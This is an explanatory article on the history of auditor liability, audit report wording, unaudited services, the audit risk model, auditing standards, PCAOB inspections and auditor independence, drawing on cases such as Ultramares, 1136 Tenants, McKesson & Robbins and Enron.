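Even where the answer is yes, the claimant may fail to prove that the opinion caused the loss, as happened to the companies in *Galoo*. If the auditor had been dishonest, the bank and both investors would have much better claims. The later market buyer may also have a claim under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, but must prove reliance on the false statement. These rules give the least protection to later buyers, who are often the largest group using a listed company's accounts.

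### Should an auditor's liability have a limit?

Some early American accountants welcomed liability. Levy quotes J. E. Sterrett, who told economists in 1908 that it would give the public confidence in audits and "deter the careless or the indifferent". The client chooses and pays the auditor, and its managers may prefer a quick audit that finds nothing. The auditor has a reason to resist if lenders and investors can sue.

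Judge Finch, who heard *Ultramares* in a lower court, argued the opposing case in a dissent. He said that an auditor who might have to pay anyone in the world would have to check so rigidly that the cost could be prohibitive, and clients would lose a limited but useful service. He argued that a lender who wanted protection could ask the auditor beforehand whether it could rely on the certificate, and the auditor could then decide how much checking the extra risk called for.

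Section 11 soon gave some evidence of the effects of heavy liability. In *Practice Under the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act* (Starkey and Henderson, 1934), the accountant Rodney Starkey reported that his firm needed at least twice as long to examine accounts for a registration statement as for an ordinary yearly audit, even for existing clients. One company's filing ran to about 1,800 pages with its exhibits. Starkey blamed a "super-cautious attitude" and thought the result would confuse investors. His evidence came from one firm, which had an interest in lighter liability, and he admitted that the new regulations required a lot of extra detail. Some of the added time also went into checking and cross-checking, as supporters of liability wanted. Starkey expected the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to be somewhat less onerous for accountants, because anyone suing under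 it would apparently have to prove reliance. He still advised accountants to take the same care under both Acts.

Insuring auditors is also difficult, because to price a policy an insurer has to estimate who might claim, how much and for how long, the three things Cardozo called indeterminate. Investors in one large company can lose more than its audit firm is worth. But neither Cardozo nor Finch gave figures on insurance, so in 1931 the danger was still a prediction.

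One of the two main ways legislators have tried to limit auditors' damages is a cap. Under Section 11, buyers cannot recover more than the offering price, but the full price of a large issue could still ruin an audit firm. German law sets a maximum sum that negligent auditors must pay. In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 lets a company and its auditor agree on a limit if the shareholders approve, but the limit applies only to the extent that it is fair and reasonable.

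The other way is proportionate liability. Suppose investors lose $10 million, and the auditor is 20% to blame. Under section 11 the auditor is "jointly and severally" liable, so the investors can collect the whole $10 million from it. The auditor may then claim contributions from the company and its managers, but it will recover nothing if they have no money left. With proportionate liability the auditor would owe $2 million, and the investors would lose the other $8 million. A 1995 reform extended proportionate liability under section 11 to outside directors but not to auditors. It did give auditors proportionate liability for claims under the 1934 Act, unless they knowingly broke the law.

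A fixed cap on an auditor's liability is easier to insure, but once losses pass the cap, the auditor owes nothing more, however large the fraud. A proportionate share grows with the loss, which preserves more of the auditor's incentive to be careful but makes the insurer's risk harder to predict.

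## How did "opinion", "audit" and "review" get fixed meanings?

American accountants rewrote their reports in the early 1930s, as courts were starting to decide cases on the exact words. Auditors' certificates commonly began "we certify", as though the auditor guaranteed the figures. But in *Ultramares*, the auditors had certified one point as a fact and used "in our opinion" when stating that the balance sheet gave a true and correct view of the company's finances. Accountants had not yet agreed on when to use that phrase or what it meant.

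### From "we certify" to "in our opinion"

The American Institute of Accountants' *Audits of Corporate Accounts* (1934) reprints the letters in which the Institute and the New York Stock Exchange settled on a standard wording. In September 1932, an Institute committee under George May warned the Exchange that much of a balance sheet depends on how a company spreads past spending over future years, and that respectable methods give very different answers. In January 1933, the Exchange nevertheless announced that companies applying for a listing after 1 July would need a certificate from independent accountants "certifying to the correctness" of their accounts.

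Suppose a company puts up a $100,000 building that will last 30 years. If it spreads the cost evenly, it charges $3,333 against each year's profit. Under the sinking-fund method, it charges about $1,505 in the first year, which is the amount it would have to save each year at 5% interest to have $100,000 at the end. May's committee noted that the choice between permissible methods could change a year's charge by 100% or more. No auditor could certify either figure as the correct one.

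The committee considered having an authority impose detailed accounting rules on all companies, as regulators did for railroads. It preferred to let each company choose its own methods within a few broad principles, disclose those methods and follow them. The auditor would then report whether the company had followed its methods, which an outsider can check.

In February 1933, nine leading accounting firms argued that an audit protecting investors against every risk would be prohibitively expensive, while a superficial one would give false security. Their model was a Federal Reserve pamphlet on audit procedures designed to give "reasonable assurance" that a borrower's finances were no worse than he claimed. These procedures would not necessarily uncover theft by employees, which large companies relied on their own internal checks to catch. The Exchange agreed that this limit was proper, but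 it wanted auditors to mention it in their reports and to judge whether the internal checks were good enough.

In December 1933 May's committee proposed that accountants sign "a report, as in England, rather than a certificate", and that they always include the words "in our (my) opinion". The Exchange approved the final form in January 1934.

| Words in the 1934 form | What they promised | What they withdrew |
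|---|---|---|
| "examined or tested accounting records" | The auditor had looked at evidence | Any suggestion that the auditor had checked everything |
| "did not make a detailed audit of the transactions" | Nothing | A thorough search for theft by staff |
| "In our opinion" | A professional judgement based on the examination | A guarantee that the figures were correct |
| "fairly present" | A fair overall picture | Exactness |
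| "accepted principles of accounting" | A standard from outside the company | A claim about what the business was really worth |
| "consistently maintained" | Figures that investors could compare with last year's | Nothing |

Blough (1937), the SEC's chief accountant, explained in *Accountants' Certificates* that federal rules followed the Institute's form. The SEC had at first required an accountant to state that, after a reasonable investigation, he believed the financial statements "are true". It later asked him instead to "state clearly the opinion" he held of the statements and of the company's accounting methods, though it still called the document a certificate.

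Accountants still did not agree on what their opinions meant. Blough complained that some listed a company's questionable practices and then gave an opinion "subject to the foregoing". Some meant this as an objection, while others only wanted investors to read the list. Some accountants also argued that a company was consistent if it used one method all year, even if it had used another the year before. The notes to the 1934 form ruled this out. Others wrote that they took no responsibility for whether the company owned its property, but Blough did not think an accountant should be able to disclaim an auditor's ordinary duties.

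### Were the accountants protecting themselves?

The timing suggests that they were. The *Ultramares* judgment came in 1931, and Congress passed the Securities Act, which imposed heavy liability on accountants, seven months before the committee's December letter. Arthur Carter, one of the letter's signers, had testified to senators about the Act. The committee also wrote that if an employee's theft escaped detection, accountants could not be expected to accept "any financial responsibility", and that the harm to their reputation would be enough to keep them careful. It preferred wording that might understate the auditor's work to wording that might lead readers to exaggerate it.

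But fear of liability explains the word "opinion" less well than it explains the exclusion of theft. May's committee had argued that accounts rest on judgement before the Securities Act existed. The Exchange, which did not face an auditor's liability, was already asking companies for their auditors' "opinion" on three points in January 1933. The word also did not give auditors much protection, since they could still be liable under section 11 for a careless opinion and under *Ultramares* for one they did not hold. The accountants had good reasons for the change apart from the lawsuits, though the lawsuits probably made them more eager.

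### The *1136 Tenants'* case

The 1934 form told auditors how to report on an audit, but accountants also did a lot of work that was not an audit and had no clear name. The lack of a clear name cost one small New York firm far more than it had earned.

1136 Tenants' Corporation was a cooperative apartment company whose managing agent, Jerome Riker, handled its money. In August 1963 Riker engaged the accountants Max Rothenberg & Co. for $600 a year. According to the New York Appellate Division's *1136 Tenants Corp. v. Max Rothenberg & Co* (1967), this was an oral agreement, made in conversations between Riker and Rothenberg, a partner in the firm. Riker was stealing from the cooperative and falsely reporting that he had paid its bills. He later pleaded guilty to embezzling about $130,000.

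The cooperative sued the accounting firm for missing the theft. The firm said it had agreed only to "write up" the books, which means arranging the client's figures into accounts without checking them. The cooperative said it had paid for an audit.

There was evidence for both versions. The previous accountants had charged the same $600, apparently for a write-up, and Rothenberg's reports warned that "No independent verifications were undertaken". But the firm left this warning off the yearly tax letters to shareholders, which said that the cooperative had paid its mortgage interest and taxes when both were long overdue. Chesarek's master's thesis, *A Basis for Evaluating the Consequences of the 1136 Tenants Case* (1975), adds that the firm billed for an "audit" and used the same word in the income statement it prepared. The firm's working papers included a page headed "Missing Invoices",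 for more than $44,000 of supposedly paid bills. The firm did not look into the missing invoices or tell the cooperative's owners about them.

In 1967 the appeal judges voted three to two to let the case go to trial. The trial judge found that the firm had agreed to an audit and awarded the cooperative $174,066.93, about 290 times the yearly fee. When the case returned to the appeal court in 1971, the dissenting judge put the judgment with interest at $237,278.83. Some retellings, including Firer (2014) in *What Every Accountant Should Know*, wrongly give that total as the amount stolen.

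The trial judge's reasoning alarmed accountants more than the sum did. He said that even a write-up required some auditing, and that the firm had a duty to detect the theft whatever it had been hired to do. He had heard confusing evidence on this point. Chesarek recounts that the cooperative's expert witness agreed that accounts are "unaudited" if the accountant has applied no auditing procedures to them, and then agreed that an accountant must apply auditing procedures to unaudited accounts.

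The appeal court upheld the award by four votes to one. In an opinion that the legal database Leagle reproduces in part, the judges accepted that the firm's job was "to audit and not merely 'write-up'" the books, and noted that a senior partner had admitted to doing more than a write-up. They held that the firm knew about the missing invoices and should at least have told its client. They did not repeat the claim that every write-up includes a search for fraud. Justice Steuer, dissenting, thought the decision made detective work part of bookkeeping. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, affirmed the judgment in 1972 without giving an opinion.

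The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), as the Institute was by then called, had supported the firm in both appeals, but its own definitions were part of the problem. Under a statement it issued in September 1967, accounts were unaudited if the accountant had applied no auditing procedures, or too few to support an opinion. The label therefore applied whether the accountant had just copied out the client's figures or spent a week questioning them. The profession's rules recommended marking each page "unaudited", but Rothenberg's firm had instead written "Subject to comments in letter of transmittal".

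### Review, compilation and agreed-upon procedures

The AICPA first responded with advice. Its *Guide for engagements of cpas to prepare unaudited financial statements* (1975) recommended a written engagement letter stating that the work was not an audit and was not intended to detect fraud. It also warned accountants against calling their checklists "audit programs". Many firms had been slow to protect themselves. In a 1972 survey that Chesarek cites, only 40% of firms knew about the *1136 Tenants'* case, 11% always used engagement letters and 48% never did.

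In December 1978 the AICPA issued its first Statement on Standards for Accounting and Review Services, which divided unaudited work for private companies into two services, compilation and review. In a compilation, the accountant puts management's information into the form of financial statements without giving any assurance on them. In a review, the accountant asks questions and compares figures to get a reasonable basis for limited assurance that the statements need no material changes.

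The table compares these services with an audit and with agreed-upon procedures. The wording follows American practice, slightly shortened.

| Service | Work done | Wording of the result | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Assesses risks, tests records and obtains evidence from outside the company | "In our opinion", the statements "present fairly, in all material respects" | Reasonable |
| Review | Questions management and looks for figures that do not fit together | "We are not aware of any material modifications that should be made" | Limited |
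| Compilation | Arranges management's figures and reads them for obvious errors | "We do not express an opinion" or provide any assurance | None |
| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out the agreed steps | A list of findings, with no opinion or conclusion | None |

Suppose a furniture maker's accounts include $200,000 owed by a customer that does not exist. An auditor might write to the customer, get no reply and find that nobody had signed for the delivery. A reviewer would notice that customers owed much more than last year, ask the manager why, and might accept a plausible answer, such as that he had won a big order. An accountant doing a compilation would normally copy the figure into the accounts. The client and its bank might instead have agreed that the accountant would match the ten largest invoices to delivery notes. The accountant would then report that one invoice had no delivery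 note, and the bank would have to decide what that meant.

In a review, the accountant says they are "not aware" of any errors in the accounts. Someone who has not examined the accounts could truthfully say the same, so the statement is useful only because the standard sets a minimum amount of work that the accountant must do before signing it. This also applies to the equivalent phrase in international standards, "nothing has come to our attention".

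Whether a service counts as assurance also determines who may perform it. Surgent (2026), a training company for accountants, teaches that audits and reviews are assurance services and require independence, while a compilation is not an assurance service. An accountant who is not independent of a client may still compile its accounts, but must disclose the lack of independence in the report. Since 2014 the American standards have also included an even lighter service, in which the accountant only prepares the statements. CAMICO, which insures accountants, still uses the *1136 Tenants'* case to explain the risks of this kind of work.

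Defining these services has not ended court disputes over which one an accountant agreed to perform. In a 2016 New York case, a town's accountant said he had agreed only to a simple review of its checking account. The judges refused to dismiss the claim against him because it was unclear whether he had agreed to an audit-level examination, according to Barclay Damon's *When Does an Accounting "Review" Become an "Audit"* (2016). A written agreement might have settled the question.

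Agreeing to provide unaudited services does not shield an accountant from liability, according to an appeal court ruling described in Auditor Liability Bulletin's *Court Allows Claims Against Accounting Firm to Proceed* (2024). The majority owners of a New York diner alleged that the founders' son had looted the business while an accounting firm compiled its accounts and prepared its taxes, and the court let their claims against the firm go ahead. The name of a service limits what the accountant has to look for, but the accountant may still be liable for ignoring something they have already seen.

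### How much assurance is reasonable?

The nine firms wrote of reasonable assurance in 1933 without saying how much that was. In 1983 the AICPA adopted a standard that gave auditors a way to think about it, known as the audit risk model:

**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material error. Inherent risk is the chance that such an error would arise if the company had no controls, such as a rule that two people must approve each payment. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to stop or correct the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. The auditor can assess inherent risk and control risk but cannot change them during the audit, so the auditor uses the model to work out how low detection risk has to be.

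Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5%, puts inherent risk at 100% and puts control risk at 50%. Then:

**detection risk = 0.05 ÷ (1.00 × 0.50) = 0.10, or 10%**

We can check this by imagining 1,000 similar companies, each with a material error. The companies' controls catch the error in 500 of them. The auditors examine the other 500 and miss 10% of the errors, which leaves 50 companies, or 5% of the total, with bad accounts and a clean opinion. If the controls were useless, control risk would be 100%, and the auditors could miss only 5% of the errors to keep the total at 5%.

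Detection risk then helps determine the amount of testing. Say that invented invoices make up 5% of the money that customers owe a company. The auditor picks dollars at random from the total and examines the invoice behind each one. The chance that every pick misses the invented invoices is 0.95 raised to the number of picks. It takes 45 picks to bring this chance below 10%, and 59 to bring it below 5%. When a company's controls are worse, the auditor needs a lower detection risk and so has to test more.

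The sampling calculation is sound, but it assumes that auditors will recognise an invented invoice if they see it. The numbers that go into the model are much less reliable. Auditors cannot measure inherent risk directly, because nobody can run the same company a thousand times without controls and count the errors. An inherent risk of 100% usually means that the auditor has chosen to be cautious, not that an error is certain. Auditors can test controls, but they cannot tell from a few dozen approved payments whether the chance of failure is 40% or 50%. The 5% target is also a convention, and many auditors simply rate the risks as high, medium or low.

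Multiplying the risks is also unreliable when they share a cause. A dishonest chief executive makes errors more likely, can override the controls and can forge the documents the auditor asks for. If the auditor rates each risk separately and overlooks the connection, the real audit risk may be far above 5%.

At a 5% audit risk, the share of clean opinions that are wrong also depends on whether companies correct the errors their auditors find. In the example, the auditors find errors at 450 companies. If all of these companies correct their accounts, all 1,000 get clean opinions, and 50 of those opinions (5%) are wrong. If they all refuse, only 550 companies get clean opinions, and the same 50 wrong opinions are about 9% of the total.

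In a review, the accountant accepts a much higher chance of missing an error than in an audit. The standards do not set a percentage for the reasonable assurance an audit gives or the limited assurance a review gives, so the two differ mainly in the kind of work done.

### Did readers understand the new words?

In the *1136 Tenants'* case, a director of the cooperative testified that he had expected an audit because he had heard the word in a discussion with the accountants. Since the 1970s, accountants have called this kind of misunderstanding part of the "expectation gap", the difference between what the public thinks auditors promise and what they do promise.

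The AICPA set up a commission on auditors' responsibilities under Manuel Cohen, a former chairman of the SEC. The commission reported in 1978, the same year as the standard on reviews and compilations. It concluded that the gap was real and that users of accounts were not mainly to blame for it. It also said that when every report has the same words, people stop reading them and treat the report as a symbol.

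Ten years later the AICPA rewrote the standard audit report. The new version stated that management was responsible for the accounts, and that the auditor had planned the work to obtain "reasonable assurance" that the accounts contained no material misstatement. Accountants had used that phrase among themselves since at least 1933, but the standard report had not included it.

Clearer wording could close only part of the gap. Brenda Porter surveyed auditors, company officers, financial professionals and members of the public in New Zealand for *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap* (1993). She attributed 34% of the gap to expectations that auditors could not reasonably meet, 16% to auditors who fell short of existing standards, and 50% to duties that the public could reasonably expect but that the law and professional standards did not require. These percentages depend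 on Porter's judgement of which duties would be worth their cost. Still, they suggest that the public often knew well enough what it wanted from an audit, but the profession had not promised it.

*Perceptions and Misperceptions Regarding the Unqualified Auditor's Report* (2011) gives more direct evidence about the words. It reports on focus groups that Glen Gray and colleagues held with finance chiefs, bankers, analysts, small investors and auditors. The groups disagreed about how much assurance an audit gives and what some of the technical terms mean. Users of accounts valued the audit, but many did not read the report. They checked whether the opinion was clean and which firm had signed it.

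## Who writes auditing standards and inspects auditors?

American accountants wrote their first general standards for auditing after a fraud that their usual methods had missed. In December 1938 McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, turned out to own much less than its audited accounts showed. About $19 million of the $87 million in assets it had reported for 1937 did not exist, according to the summary of the official investigation reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968).

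### The McKesson & Robbins fraud

The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. Two of his brothers worked for the company under false names, one as assistant treasurer and the other as head of shipping and warehousing. A third brother ran front companies from outside.

On paper, the company's Connecticut office bought crude drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which kept the goods in their own warehouses. A sales agent, W.W. Smith & Company, sold the drugs to customers abroad. A supposed Montreal bank, Manning & Company, collected the customers' money and paid the suppliers. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were all fictitious or fronts. By the end of 1937 the books showed $10 million of invented stock and $9 million of invented customer debts. The company also paid out $24.8 million of real money in these transactions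 over the years, and all but $2.9 million came back, mostly disguised as payments from customers.

The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had worked for Coster's businesses for 14 years. The American Institute of Accountants (1939) summarised their testimony in a confidential letter to its members. The suppliers' confirmations of how much stock they held came by post directly to the auditors' office, but they were forgeries, as were the invoices, shipping notices and bank statements. The auditors discussed writing to the customers, but Coster asked them not to. They agreed it was unnecessary, partly because the customers always seemed to pay and W.W. Smith had guaranteed the debts against losses of up to $900,000.

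Letters to the customers would have been much more dangerous for Coster than letters to the suppliers, because the customers were real foreign firms that had never done this kind of business with McKesson. Visiting the warehouse might also have exposed the fraud until about 1935, when the invented drugs were supposedly still in the company's own plant at Bridgeport. The auditors relied instead on stock sheets that employees had signed.

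The SEC found that the audits substantially followed what the profession then treated as mandatory. The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, but only about 3% of that time went to the units with the fraud, which accounted for about 30% of the reported assets. The SEC blamed the firm for a lack of vigilance and curiosity, and it blamed accepted practice for making stock inspections and letters to customers optional.

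Price, Waterhouse argued that no practical audit could catch a conspiracy led by a company's president, and that such conspiracies were too rare to justify the cost of looking for them. The SEC accepted that auditors could keep testing samples, because checking every transaction would only have turned up more forged documents. It also conceded that an audit might miss some minor thefts, but held that discovering gross overstatements, whoever was behind them, was "a major purpose" of an audit.

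### Generally accepted auditing standards

The American Institute of Accountants changed its rules within months. The first of its *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), issued in October 1939, required auditors to attend the stock count wherever this was "practicable and reasonable" and the stock was material, and to write to customers who owed significant sums. An English court had held in 1896 that counting stock was not an auditor's job. The Institute still left the counting to the company, but the auditor now had to watch it and could ask for test counts.

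Werntz (1939), the SEC's chief accountant, conceded in *What Is Expected of the Independent Auditor* that watching a count of goods does not prove who owns them or whether anyone will buy them. He said its main value is as a test of the company's records. If the auditor's sample matches the records, the rest of the records are more believable.

The SEC considered prescribing audit procedures itself, but left the job to the profession "until experience should prove the contrary". From March 1941, however, it required every auditor's certificate to state whether the audit had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". An earlier draft of the rule had referred to generally accepted standards, "if any", and nobody had yet written the standards down.

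A *Memorandum for American Institute of Accountants*, dated January 1941, objected that the draft turned an opinion into a statement of fact. An accountant who honestly thought a procedure was unsuitable could be liable for leaving it out if other accountants testified that it was generally accepted. Accountants would therefore be under pressure to follow procedures even when they didn't make sense for the case. SEC staff had some sympathy, but told the Institute's side that a test based on the auditor's own opinion would be hard to enforce. The SEC softened some of the wording but kept the requirement.

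The Institute's members approved a written list in September 1948. It had nine standards:

| Subject | What the standards required |
|---|---|
| The auditor | Adequate training, an independent mental attitude and due professional care |
| The work | Planning and supervision, a study of the client's internal controls, and enough competent evidence for an opinion |
| The report | A statement of whether the accounts follow accepted principles, a statement of whether they do so consistently, and a warning if their disclosures are inadequate |

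The Institute distinguished these standards from procedures, which are acts such as writing to a customer. A standard sets out how well the auditor should perform such acts and what they are meant to achieve. The standard on evidence does not specify how many customers to write to, so auditors kept much of the discretion that the memorandum had defended.

Once the phrase had an official meaning, the Institute used it to shorten the auditor's report. The new version dropped the statement that the auditor had not made a detailed audit of the transactions. Russell Harrington, a member of the committee, voted against the change because he thought the statement educated readers. Later research showing how little the public understood about audits supports his view to some extent.

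### How a standard is made

Accounting standards govern a company's figures, and auditing standards govern the auditor's work on them. If a timber merchant's stock has fallen in price since it bought the wood, an accounting standard determines what value the merchant may put in its accounts. An auditing standard requires the auditor to watch the merchant count the planks. The auditor can break that standard by not attending the count, even if the merchant's figure is correct.

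Accounting standards and auditing standards are usually written by different bodies. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes accounting standards for companies. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes auditing standards for listed companies, and the AICPA, the Institute's successor, writes them for private companies and non-profit organisations. Internationally, the International Accounting Standards Board writes accounting standards and the IAASB writes auditing standards, which take effect in countries that adopt them. A sister board of the IAASB writes ethical rules for accountants.

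A standard-setter normally studies a problem, publishes a proposed text called an exposure draft, and invites anyone to comment. It then revises the draft, votes on it and sets an effective date that gives firms time to prepare. In August 2026 the IAASB published drafts of three revised standards on audit evidence and related work. Its page *Strengthening Risk Based Audit Framework* (2026) describes a consultation open until December and a separate survey for investors, lenders and other users of accounts. Audit firms have more reason than most investors to study a long technical draft, so the boards can easily hear too much from the firms they regulate. A separate Public Interest Oversight Board checks whether the IAASB has followed its process and responded to the public interest.

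In the United States, the PCAOB's standards for auditing listed companies take effect only if the SEC also approves them, according to the board's *The Standard-Setting Process*. The board must take comments on a change and analyse its economic effects, and the SEC then invites its own comments before deciding whether to approve it.

QC 1000 shows how long setting a standard can take. It covers quality control, the system an audit firm uses to train staff, accept clients and check its own work. The PCAOB (2024) wanted to replace rules the AICPA had written decades earlier. The dates below come mainly from the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* and an earlier version of that list.

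| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| PCAOB publishes a paper asking for views | December 2019 |
| PCAOB proposes a text | November 2022 |
| PCAOB adopts the standard | 13 May 2024 |
| SEC approves it | 9 September 2024 |
| Original effective date, which the PCAOB later postponed | 15 December 2025 |
| PCAOB proposes amendments | 9 June 2026 |
| PCAOB adopts amendments | 9 September 2026 |
| SEC approves the amendments | 2 November 2026 |
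| New effective date | 15 December 2026 |

The 2024 vote was four to one, according to CFO Dive. The dissenter, Christina Ho, supported a modern standard but thought the board was rushing. Accounting Today's *PCAOB OKs auditor responsibility and quality control standards* reports that she also argued firms would pass the costs on to companies and, through them, to investors. By 2026 the board had new leaders. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that their June proposal would remove several requirements, including one for the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control.

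### From peer review to the PCAOB

For decades after 1948, nobody regularly checked whether auditors were following the standards. The SEC could bar an accountant from working on accounts filed with it, but it usually learned of a bad audit after the company had failed. Werntz had complained about this delay in 1939.

In the 1970s, after another run of corporate scandals, congressional committees threatened to regulate auditors directly. The AICPA responded in 1977 with a peer review programme for firms that audited listed companies. Every three years, another accounting firm examined each firm's quality control and a sample of its audits, then published an opinion. A Public Oversight Board, which the profession paid for, monitored the programme but could not punish anyone.

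Critics thought the large firms had little reason to be hard on each other, since each would eventually be reviewed too. Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean review shortly after the collapse of Enron, an energy company Andersen had audited. Still, *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Hilary and Lennox, 2005) found that firms tended to gain clients after a clean review and lose them after a critical one, which suggests that companies found the reviews informative.

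Congress replaced peer review for auditors of listed companies with the PCAOB, which it created in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The PCAOB is a private, non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its members and approves its budget and rules. Fees from listed companies and securities dealers pay for most of its work.

A firm must register with the PCAOB before auditing a company listed in the United States, even if the firm is abroad. The board writes the standards for those audits. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least every three years. It can also fine firms and accountants, bar individuals and cancel a firm's registration. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million, its largest penalty up to then, for widespread cheating on internal training exams.

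PCAOB inspectors choose some of an audit firm's audits, usually favouring riskier ones, and concentrate on difficult areas such as revenue. They read the auditors' working papers and question the team, but do not repeat the audit. The public part of the inspection report describes audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion, without naming the clients. Criticisms of the firm's quality control stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year.

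### Do inspections improve audits?

PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% to 20%. A deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors deliberately pick risky audits, so the rates do not apply to audits in general, and a fall could come from inspectors choosing easier audits as well as from auditors doing better work.

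A better test compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with similar auditors it could not. Foreign companies listed in the United States allowed this comparison, because China and several European countries kept American inspectors out for years. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The countries that refused access may have differed in other ways, and the extra warnings could partly reflect caution, but caution alone is a less likely explanation for the drop in apparent manipulation.

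The PCAOB first inspected firms in mainland China and Hong Kong in 2022, and found deficiencies in seven of the eight audits it reviewed. We would expect this if inspection keeps auditors careful, but the sample is only eight audits from two firms.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) studied how investors responded to inspections, which began to affect companies at different times depending on their auditor and financial year-end. After inspections began, share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits or losses, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that auditors outside the United States increased their market share by 4% to 6% after the PCAOB published their inspection reports.

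Some of the improvement may have come from bad auditors leaving. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) counts more than 600 small auditors that stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 Act. These auditors generally had worse records in peer reviews and inspections than the ones that stayed. Their former clients were more likely to get a warning about possible failure from the next auditor. Registration and the prospect of inspection may therefore have raised average quality without making any particular auditor more careful.

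The main objection to inspections is that inspectors reward paperwork. They judge an audit mostly from its files, and under PCAOB standards an auditor's word alone cannot prove that an undocumented step took place. An auditor who fears an inspection may therefore spend too much time documenting routine checks and too little thinking about whether the client's story makes sense. Partners interviewed for *PCAOB Inspections: Public Accounting Firms on "Trial"* (Westermann, Cohen and Trompeter, 2019) felt that they had to defend their judgements as if they were on trial.

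KPMG's American firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that PCAOB inspectors planned to examine, and its staff reworked some of the files before the inspectors arrived. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019 for this and for cheating on training exams. The episode shows that the firm cared a great deal about inspections, and that a firm can improve its inspection results without improving most of its audits.

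But the files do seem to reveal something about the quality of the work, beyond how neatly it was documented. Aobdia (2019), in *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?*, used confidential inspection data and found that companies were more likely to have to correct their accounts later if inspectors had judged their audits deficient.

Inspectors are probably less useful when the standards are flawed. In 1938 an inspector could have criticised Price, Waterhouse for ignoring odd details in the records, but not for failing to write to customers, because no standard required it.

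### The PCAOB and British audit reform in 2026

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. Supporters argued that the two bodies duplicated each other's work. Opponents replied that the SEC would have to rebuild a specialised staff and renegotiate the agreements that let inspectors work abroad. Senators dropped the provision after the Senate's parliamentarian ruled in June that it did not qualify for the special procedure they were using to pass the bill.

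The PCAOB has survived but is changing under its new chair, Demetrios Logothetis. He plans to revamp the inspection programme and QC 1000, according to *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (Cohn, 2026). In August the board was also preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026). *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) describes the board's first public consultation on which standards and rules to work on. The studies of inspection cover the older regime, so they do not show whether a lighter one would work as well.

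Britain's regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), writes auditing standards based on the IAASB's, inspects the audits of listed companies and other important businesses, and can fine auditors. In 2023 it fined KPMG £21 million over audits of Carillion, a construction and services company that had collapsed in January 2018. The collapse also led the government to ask Sir John Kingman, a former Treasury official, to review the FRC. In December 2018 Kingman recommended replacing it with a stronger body, the Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority, because the FRC had grown piecemeal and some of its work lacked a proper legal basis. For example, it could discipline directors responsible for false accounts only if they were accountants.

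Successive governments accepted most of this plan but did not pass the law it needed. Ministers promised a draft bill in July 2024 and abandoned it in January 2026, citing the burden on business and a lack of parliamentary time. They said they would still strengthen the FRC's legal basis when Parliament had time.

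## What makes an auditor independent?

The international ethics code for accountants requires auditors to be independent both in fact and in appearance. An auditor is independent in fact if nobody's interests, including the auditor's own, affect the conclusion, and independent in appearance if a reasonable and informed outsider would see no reason to doubt this. Independence in fact is a state of mind that nobody can inspect, so most of the detailed rules deal with ties that outsiders can see. For example, the rules forbid a partner from owning $500 of a client's shares, even if he would judge its accounts fairly. Rules about ties would not stop a partner who has none from approving bad accounts to avoid an argument.

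Views on which ties threaten an auditor's independence have changed. A British rule of 1845 required auditors to own a share in the company, which gave them a shareholder's reason to watch the directors. Today the worry is that an auditor who owns shares will not want to publish news that lowers their price. Colonel Carter used a simpler test in 1933, when he told American senators why a company's controller could not replace an outside auditor. In testimony that Wiesen reprints, he said the controller "is in the employ of the company" and "subject to the orders of his superiors". An outside auditor is not subject to those orders but is still paid by the company.

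### Five threats to independence

The ethics code lists five kinds of threat. Suppose an accounting firm audits a brewery:

- Self-interest: the brewery provides a fifth of the firm's income, and the firm cannot afford to lose it.
- Self-review: the firm valued the brewery's trademarks last spring and must now judge whether that value is right.
- Advocacy: the firm argues the brewery's side in a tax dispute, then has to report neutrally on the same tax bill.
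- Familiarity: the same partner has led the audit for 15 years and has stopped questioning what the finance director tells her.
- Intimidation: the finance director says he will hire another firm unless the partner accepts his estimate of bad debts.

A threat is a reason for concern and does not prove bias. The firm can remove it, for example by refusing the valuation work, or reduce it with a safeguard, such as having a partner with no connection to the brewery review the audit. If neither is enough, the firm has to give up the client.

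### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen's work for Enron, which went bankrupt in December 2001, involved most of these threats. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other services that year. Andersen had also done internal audit work for Enron, so it was partly reviewing its own work. It charged $5.7 million for advice on deals with partnerships that Enron executives ran, and then audited the accounts that included those deals.

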